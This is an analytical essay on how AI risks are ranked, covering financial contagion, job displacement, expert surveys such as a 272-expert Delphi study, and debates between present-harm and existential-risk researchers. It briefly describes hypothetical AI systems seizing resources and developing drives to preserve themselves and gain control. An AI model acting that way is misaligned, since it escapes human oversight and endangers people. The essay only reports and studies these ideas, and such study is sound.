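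Sharing a supplier can have similar effects even if the model makes no mistakes. If ten banks used one AI company to check payments and its service went down, all ten might have to delay payments at once. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks and finance ministries from the largest economies, focused on this dependence in an October 2025 report. It found that regulators were still at an early stage in monitoring how financial firms use AI and lacked much of the data they needed.

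Automated trading can turn a small fall in prices into a large one. Suppose many funds use models that sell when a share drops by 3 percent. The first sales push the price down further, which causes other models to sell. This doesn't require advanced AI. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares lost almost 1,000 points, much of it within minutes, and recovered most of the loss the same day. More capable models could make such falls worse if they were trained on the same data and made the same trades. They could also limit such falls if some detected that the price was too low and bought.

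Regulators have a response to falling share prices that works quickly enough. For most of the trading day, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 index automatically stops all share trading on US exchanges for 15 minutes. Bank deposits have no automatic pause. Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed it the next day. If AI assistants managed people's savings and all moved them at the first sign of trouble, a bank run could take minutes.

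AI also helps criminals imitate people whom bank staff and customers trust. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video meeting in which the colleagues he saw were deepfakes. That loss fell on one company, but deepfakes could do wider harm if the same cloned voices got past the checks at many banks, or if a convincing fake announcement caused customers to withdraw their money. Banks could limit the damage by delaying unusual transfers, though this would also slow down genuine ones.

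### A fall in AI share prices is a different risk

Investors could lose a great deal of money on AI companies even if banks' models work correctly and no fraudster uses a deepfake. The Bank of England warned in October 2025 that shares in technology companies focused on AI looked expensive. If profits fall short of investors' hopes, share prices could fall, construction of data centres could slow and lenders who financed them could lose money. Regulators know this danger from earlier booms, and they can ask banks how much they have lent to such projects and require them to hold enough capital to survive the losses.

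A crash in AI share prices and a failure of AI models shared by banks could have opposite causes. Share prices might collapse because the technology proves less useful than expected, which would also make mass displacement of workers less likely. Shared models become more dangerous when AI is useful enough for every bank to depend on it. The two could still occur together, for instance if trading models trained on years of rising prices all reacted badly to the first large fall.

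### How many tasks AI will take over

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI's effects over ten years to be modest. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimates that AI could affect about 20 percent of the tasks in the US economy, and that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of those within a decade, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. With an average cost saving of 14.4 percent on each, productivity would rise by about 0.66 percent in ten years (0.046 × 0.144).

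Anton Korinek thinks governments should prepare for much faster change. His 2023 article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine describes several possibilities to plan for, including one in which AI can do everything people can do within five years and wages collapse. Dario Amodei, who is not an economist and whose company sells AI, has gone further and warned that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within one to five years.

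They disagree mainly about how many tasks AI will soon do more cheaply than people. In the earlier example, employers could absorb 3 million displaced people a year. If 4.6 percent of tasks corresponded to 4.6 percent of the 164 million jobs in the United States, AI would displace about 7.5 million people in ten years, or 750,000 a year, well below that limit. If AI took over 40 percent of tasks instead, it would displace about 6.6 million people a year, more than twice the limit.

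Automating a share of tasks doesn't necessarily eliminate the same share of jobs. If AI does a fifth of the work of five accountants, their firm may dismiss one, or it may keep all five and take on more clients. Past technologies also created new tasks. The people affected could therefore face a hard transition even if Acemoglu's low estimate is right, and a high share of automated tasks need not cause mass unemployment.

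Acemoglu's estimate relies on early studies of AI, many of which covered tasks with a clear measure of success. He expects smaller gains on harder tasks that depend on context. The German managers' answers support him, since the managers were less willing to give such work to AI. Models are rapidly becoming able to do more in tests, which counts against fixing the share of affected tasks at 20 percent. But only employers' decisions can show how many of those tasks are worth automating.

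The share of displaced workers who find work again matters as much as the number displaced. The US government's main survey of displaced workers runs only once every two years.

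## How AI dangers are ranked and what experts put first

Researchers use at least three rules for ranking AI dangers, and these can put the same dangers in different orders. A government would need such a rule if, for example, it had money for only one new programme and had to choose between retraining people who have lost their jobs to AI and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Retraining would prevent lost wages, which statisticians can count, while screening might prevent deaths in a pandemic that may never happen.

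### Probability times severity

The most familiar rule multiplies the chance of a danger by the harm it would do:

expected harm = probability × severity

Suppose that over five years, bad medical advice from chatbots has a 50 percent chance of killing 1,000 people, and a virus designed with AI has a 0.1 percent chance of killing 10 million. The expected harm is 500 deaths from the advice and 10,000 from the virus, so the virus comes first even though it will almost certainly never appear. If the chance of the virus is 0.001 percent instead, its expected harm is 100 deaths and the medical advice comes first, but nobody has records that would show which probability is right.

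The rule also needs a common unit of harm. When US transport officials decide whether a safer road is worth its cost, they value each death prevented at about $13 million. There is no accepted figure for a rigged election or a court that people no longer trust, so anyone who ranks such harms alongside deaths has to decide how bad they are relative to a death, whether or not they say so.

### A limit on tolerable risk

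Safety engineers often set a limit and call for action whenever a risk exceeds it. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many of the country's large dams, treats a chance of failure above 1 in 10,000 a year as a reason to reduce the risk or study it further. Its engineers can apply this limit without a precise estimate. If one puts a dam's yearly chance of failure at 1 in 500 and another at 1 in 2,000, they still agree that the dam needs attention.

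But a limit doesn't rank the dangers that exceed it. It also works best for things like dams, which have a long record of failures to learn from.

### Where the next dollar does most

Neither rule considers how much good an effort to reduce a danger would do. Many charitable funders therefore use a third rule, which 80,000 Hours helped to popularise:

benefit of an extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

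Importance is the harm that solving the whole problem would prevent. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in spending would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar would increase spending on the problem, so it is high when spending is low.

Suppose one danger has an expected toll of a million lives. The world spends $1 billion a year on it, and doubling that would reduce the danger by 1 percent. An extra $1 million increases spending by 0.1 percent, so it saves 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 10 lives. A smaller danger has an expected toll of 10,000 lives, but the world spends only $1 million a year on it, and doubling that would reduce the danger by 10 percent. The same extra $1 million saves 10,000 × 0.10 × 1 = 1,000 lives. The smaller danger should get the money, although its advantage will shrink as more funders give to it.

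Neglect can be misleading, because people may be ignoring a problem for the good reason that nobody knows how to solve it. The formula accounts for this only if the person using it scores the problem low on tractability.

### Important research that $10 million can't finish

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, applied part of this third rule to technical research on making AI reliable and secure. They divided the field into 105 areas, and 53 experts rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed with two statements about the areas they knew. The first, on importance, was that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that about $10 million of extra funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and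 colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to score each area's "promise" out of 25. They didn't ask about neglectedness.

Research on which abilities emerge as AI models get larger ranked first, with a score of 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25). Tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons came next, with 20.22. Six of the ten most promising areas were ways to improve tests for dangerous capabilities.

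Eight areas scored high for importance but low for tractability. They included protecting a model's files from theft, making sure nobody has tampered with the hardware, understanding how a model reasons, and extracting the knowledge it contains. Suppose hardware security had scored 4.7 for importance and 2.5 for tractability. Its promise score, the product of the two, would be 11.75, below the 15.05 of a less important area with scores of 3.5 and 4.3. That would be a reason for a foundation with $10 million to fund something else, but not for a government with $1 billion. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes, lasting two to five years, for AI-specific security and infrastructure.

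The scores rest on very few answers. Only about a tenth of the 515 researchers invited took part, and only three people rated the importance of the top area. If one of them had answered 4 instead of 5, its promise score would have been 19.8 and it would have come third. O'Brien and colleagues also recruited many of the experts for their important papers in one of the areas, and researchers may overrate their own specialities. The survey excluded laws and public policy, so it can't show whether $10 million would do more good if spent on technical research or on legal work.

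### The Delphi study of 272 experts

In June 2026, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland published a comparison of a much wider range of dangers. They ran a Delphi study, an anonymous survey in several rounds, with 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts first answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November, after seeing how the others had answered and why. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

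The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. "Substantial" harm, the middle level, included 1 to 99 deaths or a loss of up to $100 million. "Severe" harm included up to a million deaths or a loss of up to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" harm included more than a million deaths, a loss of at least $100 billion, or comparable damage to society.

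The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices but take no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they also make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

The researchers ranked the risks by mean severity, the average level of harm on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). These were the five most severe under business as usual:

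| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities, such as deception or weapons development, that could lead to mass harm through misuse, misaligned AI or a malfunction. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or countries racing one another and releasing unsafe systems as a result. "Power centralisation" is close to what other researchers call power concentration, but also covers an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. "False information" covers errors that AI systems spread by accident, since the study lists deliberate propaganda separately.

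The top five are nearly tied, with only 0.05 points between first and fifth. The estimates of catastrophe are also imprecise. Even the 95 percent intervals for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1 to 27.5 percent) and false information (8.9 to 18.1 percent) overlap.

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. With mitigation, no risk fell below 5 percent, and five stayed above 10 percent. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12 percent, while power centralisation and the combined category of inequality and unemployment were each at 11 percent.

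The experts also rated who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. They considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, but gave most of the responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and developers of general-purpose AI. They thought the information, finance and national security sectors were the most exposed.

### Why equal averages can hide unequal dangers

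Mean severity counts every step on the scale equally, so it only resembles probability times severity. Moving from severe to catastrophic harm can involve hundreds of thousands more deaths, but it adds one point, the same as moving from negligible to minor harm.

Someone who wants to limit expected losses would do better to look at each risk's chance of catastrophe than at its mean severity. Suppose experts split their points on one risk equally between substantial and severe harm, and on another equally between minor and catastrophic harm. Both have a mean severity of 3.5, but if all the harm is financial, the expected loss from the first is at most about $5 billion (half of $100 million plus half of $10 billion), while the expected loss from the second is at least $50 billion. Weapons and cyberattacks have the same mean severity as competitive dynamics, but their chance of catastrophe is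 more than four percentage points higher.

A limit on tolerable risk shows more clearly which risks require action, but it hardly ranks them. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's summary, most established frameworks would call a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable" and require measures against it. That is about 2.1 percent a year (1 − 0.9^(1/5)), roughly 200 times the Bureau of Reclamation's figure for dams. If the estimates are right, a government would have to act on 18 risks at once and would still need another rule to decide where to start.

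### Four risks in four orders

The same data can produce several rankings. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Priority Risk View* lets visitors sort the 24 risks by the chance of catastrophe or by mean severity, and shows how much mitigation would change each. The table below compares four of the risks. Its last column comes from a separate question in which all the experts, whatever their field, chose the three risks that most concerned them.

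| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With mitigation | Reduction in percentage points | Experts who chose it among their top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | about 10 | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 9 | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 7 | 23.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | about 10 | no more than 21.6% |

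Dangerous capabilities rank first by chance of catastrophe under business as usual, just ahead of weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralisation ranks third and competitive dynamics last.

When the dangers are ranked by how much mitigation would reduce them, competitive dynamics move from last place to a tie for first with dangerous capabilities. If the reduction is measured as a share of the original risk, competitive dynamics rank first alone, because mitigation would remove more than half of the danger from competition and around two fifths of each of the others. Power centralisation drops to last place.

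Competitive dynamics again rank last when the dangers are ordered by the risk left after mitigation. Dangerous capabilities tie with weapons and cyberattacks at 12 percent, and power centralisation follows at 11 percent.

In the vote on top concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first and power centralisation second, ahead of dangerous capabilities. Competitive dynamics were not in the top five.

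A minister with a limited budget for ordinary safety measures would care most about how much those measures reduce each risk. But if the decision is whether ordinary measures are enough, or whether to restrict the most capable systems, the risk that remains matters more. Power centralisation then deserves more attention than it would if judged by its small reduction, because the experts expect ordinary measures to leave most of that risk in place.

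None of these rankings shows where additional money would do the most good. The researchers didn't ask what the measures would cost or how well any particular one would work. Reducing one risk by ten percentage points might require a few safety rules, while the same reduction in another might require a treaty between rival countries. The researchers also deliberately kept their description of the mitigation scenario brief, so experts may have imagined different policies. The largest reductions may be due partly to the largest risks having the most room to fall.

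Competitive dynamics are also hard to rank because they are "an instrumental risk that creates other risks," as Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, says in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. If a race leads a company to release a model that helps someone build a weapon, slowing the race also reduces the danger from weapons. Someone who ranks the four dangers separately may therefore undervalue measures to slow the race.

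### A million deaths or $100 billion

The experts had to consider ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses, and damage to democracy and privacy. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told them to use the highest severity level that any of these harms reached. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would therefore count as catastrophic.

Some news coverage left out that the experts' estimate of about 21 percent also covers outcomes in which nobody dies. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes it as a one-in-five chance that AI will acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do enough damage to kill millions of people, although it gives the full definition further down. The study doesn't give the share of the estimate that concerns deaths.

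Equating a million deaths with a $100 billion loss implies a rate of $100,000 per death. At the $13 million per death that US transport officials use, $100 billion is equivalent to fewer than 8,000 deaths. O'Brien and colleagues pair 100 deaths with $10 billion, which implies $100 million per death, a thousand times the Delphi figure. Neither team meant to put a price on life, but a low financial threshold makes it easier for a mainly financial danger to count as catastrophic.

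The researchers originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already do more damage than that every year. Pandemic fraud in US unemployment payments would reach even the higher threshold, although that loss was spread over several years and the country's economy did not collapse. The change also left a gap in the scale, since a loss of $50 billion is too large to count as severe and too small to count as catastrophic.

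Harm to institutions fits the scale less well than deaths or money. The breakdown of democratic institutions and an authoritarian takeover count as severe, while catastrophic harm requires a global collapse of democracy or irreversible authoritarian rule. The researchers acknowledge that irreversible authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also say that experts may find it easier to picture the thresholds for a security attack than for gradual social change, and that this could affect the ratings.

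The 24 risks don't include the overloading of courts and benefits offices. The nearest category is "governance failure", which means that rules and oversight don't keep up with AI. An expert who thought overloaded public services were the most urgent problem would have had to fit them into that category or leave them out.

### Risks that the experts may have counted twice

If someone used AI to design a virus, the resulting deaths could count under weapons and cyberattacks and also under dangerous capabilities, because both definitions include developing weapons. The top two risks in the table may therefore be rated so highly in large part because of the same imagined disasters.

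The researchers warn against combining these probabilities into an overall chance of catastrophe, because they didn't ask about the combined chance and the risks are probably related. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 percent (1 − 0.9^18), but only if the risks were independent.

How the researchers divided the risks also affected the vote on top concerns. Deliberate disinformation, surveillance and influence received votes from 22.1 percent of experts, and the loss of a shared sense of reality from 21.6 percent. If these had been a single option, between 22.1 and 43.7 percent of experts would have picked it, depending on how many voted for both. It could easily have beaten weapons and cyberattacks, which came first with 26.8 percent.

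### Who was on the panel

Experts rated only the risks they knew, so the figures came from different groups. Environmental harm was rated by 34 experts, weapons and cyberattacks by 84, and lack of transparency in AI systems by 163. This meant that someone who studies hiring discrimination didn't have to guess about viruses. But people often choose a field because they think its dangers are serious, so the ranking may partly reflect how worried each group of specialists tends to be.

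The vote on top concerns avoids this problem because everyone chose from the full list, and its results differ noticeably from the severity ranking. Overreliance on AI came eighth in the vote but 20th by severity. However, many votes came from people without expertise in the risk they chose, and recent news may have influenced their choices.

The researchers found some participants through a public form on which people could nominate themselves. They invited another 826 people through channels they could track, and 163 of them completed the survey. People worried about AI may have been more willing to spend time on the survey. About four fifths of the panel came from Europe or North America, and nine members worked for companies that develop the most advanced AI. Participants needed experience or publications in AI risk, but they didn't need a record of accurate forecasts.

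An average can also hide strong disagreement. If 60 experts gave a risk a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and 20 gave it 69 percent, the average would be 21 percent, which none of them believed. The researchers report sharp disagreement of this general kind about catastrophic outcomes, especially for risks with no past cases, and the three rounds didn't settle it.

### Much lower figures from forecasters

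In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, debated the chances of global disasters. The institute counted an AI disaster as a catastrophe if it killed at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. The median AI specialist put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.01 percent.

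The Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the specialists' estimate and 2,000 times the superforecasters'. Much of the gap must come from different definitions, since the tournament required 800 times as many deaths and didn't count financial losses. But the specialists' estimate was 35 times the superforecasters' even though both groups used the same definition, so the estimates also depend on who is asked.

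The Delphi researchers say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. They cite a question on the website Metaculus about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. The Delphi figures compare more favorably with forecasts on that question than with the tournament's, because the Metaculus question has a much lower death threshold.

Superforecasters have good records on elections and wars but have underestimated AI. In the same tournament, they gave AI about a 2 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave it about 9 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust very low estimates that assume AI will improve slowly. It doesn't show that the Delphi panel is right, because people can correctly predict what AI will be able to do and still exaggerate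 the harm.

### What other experts and the public were asked

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts, reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. It divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. It doesn't rank the risks or give them probabilities. Readers can use it to judge how strong the evidence is for each danger, but they have to decide for themselves which should come first.

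AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 about 11 possible developments over the next 30 years. The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, ranked first, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The manipulation of public opinion came second, at 79 percent. The researchers were next most concerned about AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses and about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, at 73 percent each.

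This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Delphi ranking, in which inadvertent false information came fifth. A researcher who is sure that deepfakes will do some harm may be very concerned about them but still doubt that they will kill a million people or cost $100 billion by 2030. The percentages also aren't comparable, because AI Impacts let people express concern about everything on its list, whereas the Delphi experts could choose only three risks.

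Small changes in wording also affected the answers. When AI Impacts asked some of the researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5 percent. When it asked others how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, the median was 10 percent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

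The Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions in 2024. The two groups were about equally worried about inaccurate information from AI, with 66 percent of the public and 70 percent of the experts extremely or very concerned. They differed much more about AI leading to job losses, with 56 percent of the public extremely or very concerned, compared with 25 percent of the experts.

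## Why researchers put different dangers first

The public and the AI experts in Pew's survey may have disagreed about job losses because they made different predictions or because they had different values. *Why They Disagree* (2025) uses software to map the arguments that leading optimists and pessimists made on the Lex Fridman podcast about extinction, jobs and human relationships. The two sides disagreed mainly about cause and effect and about what would happen, and much less about morals. Evidence can in principle settle such factual disagreements, but when an earlier project had opposing experts discuss AI risk for months, their views hardly moved closer together. The podcast study also leaves out discrimination, where differences in values may matter more.

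### Harms that people already suffer

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he hadn't committed. Face recognition software had wrongly matched his photograph to a shop's security footage. In 2024, the police agreed not to arrest anyone based on such a match alone. People who prioritize existing harms cite cases like this one because the harm has already happened, the victim can describe how it affected him, and a simple rule can make it less likely to happen again.

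Other existing harms affect far more people. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that helped US hospitals choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost and used that as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients had cost less than white patients who were equally ill, so the software ranked them as healthier than they were. The researchers estimated in 2019 that correcting the fault would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. AI also depends on badly paid work. *Time* reported in 2023 that Kenyans who labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI took home less than $2 an hour.

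People who hold this position also want companies to answer for the damage they do now. If nobody can make a company fix a discriminatory product, there is little reason to expect anyone will be able to restrain the same company when it has a more dangerous product.

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, argues that the people who define "safety" decide whose suffering counts as a catastrophe. Silva draws on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who wrote that modern Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as if he stood for all of humanity. On this account, researchers classify harm to Black people as "bias", however severe it is, and reserve the word "catastrophe" for dangers that also threaten the people who define safety. AI companies' safety frameworks partly support this argument. Most commit the company to act when a model becomes too capable of helping with weapons or hacking. Few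 set a similar trigger for a model that systematically disadvantages Black people in housing, jobs or criminal justice, though Silva says NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks do cover discrimination.

Silva also used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Safety research grew from 0.5 percent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025 and overtook ethics research. Only 11 percent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Some of this difference comes from Silva's definitions. Each paper could belong to only one field, and ethics included discrimination, so a paper about racist software would nearly always count as ethics. The gap in the companies' frameworks doesn't depend on classifying papers.

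Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has replied to questions about present dangers that once everyone is extinct, other issues no longer matter. That is true, but it doesn't show where the next million dollars should go. Spending it to prevent extinction might reduce the risk by too little to measure, while using it to correct hospital software would help thousands of patients. Researchers could settle part of this dispute by measuring what spending achieves against each kind of harm, but measurement can't settle whether people whom society has already wronged have a stronger claim to help.

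Many AI researchers don't fit either camp. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 of them in summer 2024 and asked for their single greatest worry. About 3 percent named existential risk. Adding answers about alignment and control, very advanced AI, and disempowerment could bring the total to as much as 10 percent, depending on how many answers fell into more than one category. But only 4.5 percent named bias and 4 percent privacy. Malicious use came first, with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse and misinformation. The experts in the Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), were similarly divided. The survey answers also reveal little about researchers' other worries, since someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 5 percent could still worry more about fraud.

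### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other concerns

Critics often complain that talk of extinction takes attention, money and talent away from existing harms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls this the distraction argument. It also describes a complaint that the recommendations of AI ethics are hard to put into practice.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to test whether such narratives draw attention away from immediate harms. Some participants read five news headlines, with short texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing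 various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely such outcomes were and how much they would matter, and in the third they made all three ratings.

The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they made people think AI was slightly more capable of causing such harms. The best evidence that existential risk distracts people from immediate harms came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated the impact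 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

Gilardi told the University of Zurich's news service that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". People can worry about two dangers at once, but money a foundation spends on one is no longer available for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. They also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to years of news coverage and lobbying.

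*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and questions each one. One version holds that frightening predictions make AI seem powerful, which attracts investment and draws attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if the predictions attracted investors, someone would still have to show that the extra money left less for dealing with discrimination.

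Silva's figures don't show this either. The ten conferences accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025, so safety research could have overtaken ethics research without any researchers leaving ethics. The evidence from legislation is just as hard to interpret. The European Union has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, which include software for selecting job applicants, as part of a package meant to simplify digital rules. That suggests pressure from business at least as much as fear of extinction.

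A better test would track grants and hearings. Researchers could check whether foundations that took up catastrophic risks then cut their grants for work on discrimination by more than similar foundations that had not taken up those risks. They could make the same comparison for legislative committees and their hearings.

### One disaster or many small failures

The argument about distraction assumes that existing harms and existential risk are separate problems. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, disputes this. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. Under what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, it would come as a sudden, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources to pursue its goal. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have mostly written about this kind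 of catastrophe. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until it collapses after a shock it could once have survived.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments have failed to fund an adequate basic income. Automated trading has made markets less stable. People who know they are under surveillance keep their objections to themselves. None of these problems threatens humanity by itself.

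Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets collapse, hospitals and communication networks fail, and people riot. Years of fakes have left them distrustful and divided, which makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to organise a common response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

The years before the attack matter because disruption during them wears down society's ability to recover. If this ability starts at 100 points, and each year AI-related disruption removes 5 points while repairs restore 4, it falls to 70 after 30 years. A blackout that removes 40 points would then leave it at 30, compared with 60 in the first year. If society cannot recover below 40 points, the later blackout causes collapse. Had repairs restored 5 points a year, the same blackout would have left it at 60 whenever it came. The accumulative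 hypothesis therefore depends on whether AI does damage faster than institutions repair it. People who argue about whether institutions will adapt are disputing the same thing.

One objection is that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is much more closely connected, and that COVID-19 quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but most economies recovered from it. Kasirzadeh's scenario also includes a simultaneous attack on three continents, which people who fear sudden catastrophes would want to prevent anyway. The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh doesn't assign it a probability.

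The two hypotheses call for different protections, and Kasirzadeh wants governments to adopt both. She recommends central oversight of advanced AI, international monitoring and emergency plans to guard against a decisive catastrophe. For an accumulative one, she wants separate bodies to monitor their own sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

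Recovery times could provide evidence for or against the accumulative hypothesis. If hospitals took three weeks to recover from a typical ransomware attack in one year and five weeks from a similar attack some years later, their resilience would be falling. Shorter recovery times would count against the hypothesis, at least for hospitals. They would be weak evidence about the risk of a decisive catastrophe, which might come without any earlier decline in resilience.

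### Whether AI is a tool or an agent

People who expect AI to remain a tool have little reason to fear a sudden takeover. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that someone can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Other experts see AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control.

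Experts rated their agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Of all the experts, 43 percent agreed with the statement, but 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. So at least a fifth thought the risks were overstated but still thought technical researchers should be concerned about them.

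Field also asked how well the experts knew certain ideas from safety research. Only 21 percent knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. This is the idea that systems with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as staying switched on. Another idea was scalable oversight, or methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent thought that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others.

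Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and a job in AI safety could both teach someone the vocabulary and surround them with worried colleagues. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated was also modest, at −0.23, so one accounts statistically for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. At most about ten of the experts were safety researchers, and most of those came from the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey.

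The survey included a more direct test of whether information changes minds. Field randomly assigned each expert to read one of four short texts: three warnings about advanced technology and an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions changed little, and Field found no statistically significant effect. Only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 for each text, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. It also didn't measure the effect of months of study.

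In O'Donovan and colleagues' larger survey, 51 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the researchers did not define, is inevitable. People who agreed were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 percent compared with 1 percent) and less likely to name hype (2 percent compared with 10 percent). But they were also more likely to name privacy and to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Evidently, people who expect very powerful AI don't all have the same priorities. O'Donovan and colleagues caution that the differences between the two groups don't show cause and effect.

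The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, says its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, is about whether AI will begin to improve itself repeatedly within two to ten years. Yet in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written jointly in 2025, the two groups agree on much of what will happen before then. Both expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but thought it might still fail to book a flight reliably in 2029. Neither high benchmark scores nor clumsy mistakes can therefore show which group is right.

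The groups also agreed that automating part of AI research would speed up the whole, but not dramatically, because the remaining human work would hold it back. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace is compatible with that. Better evidence would come once AI does nearly all of the research. *AI 2027* will have been right about the main point if progress then accelerates sharply, and Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right if it continues to depend on slow trials outside the laboratory.

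### Institutions as a means to everything else

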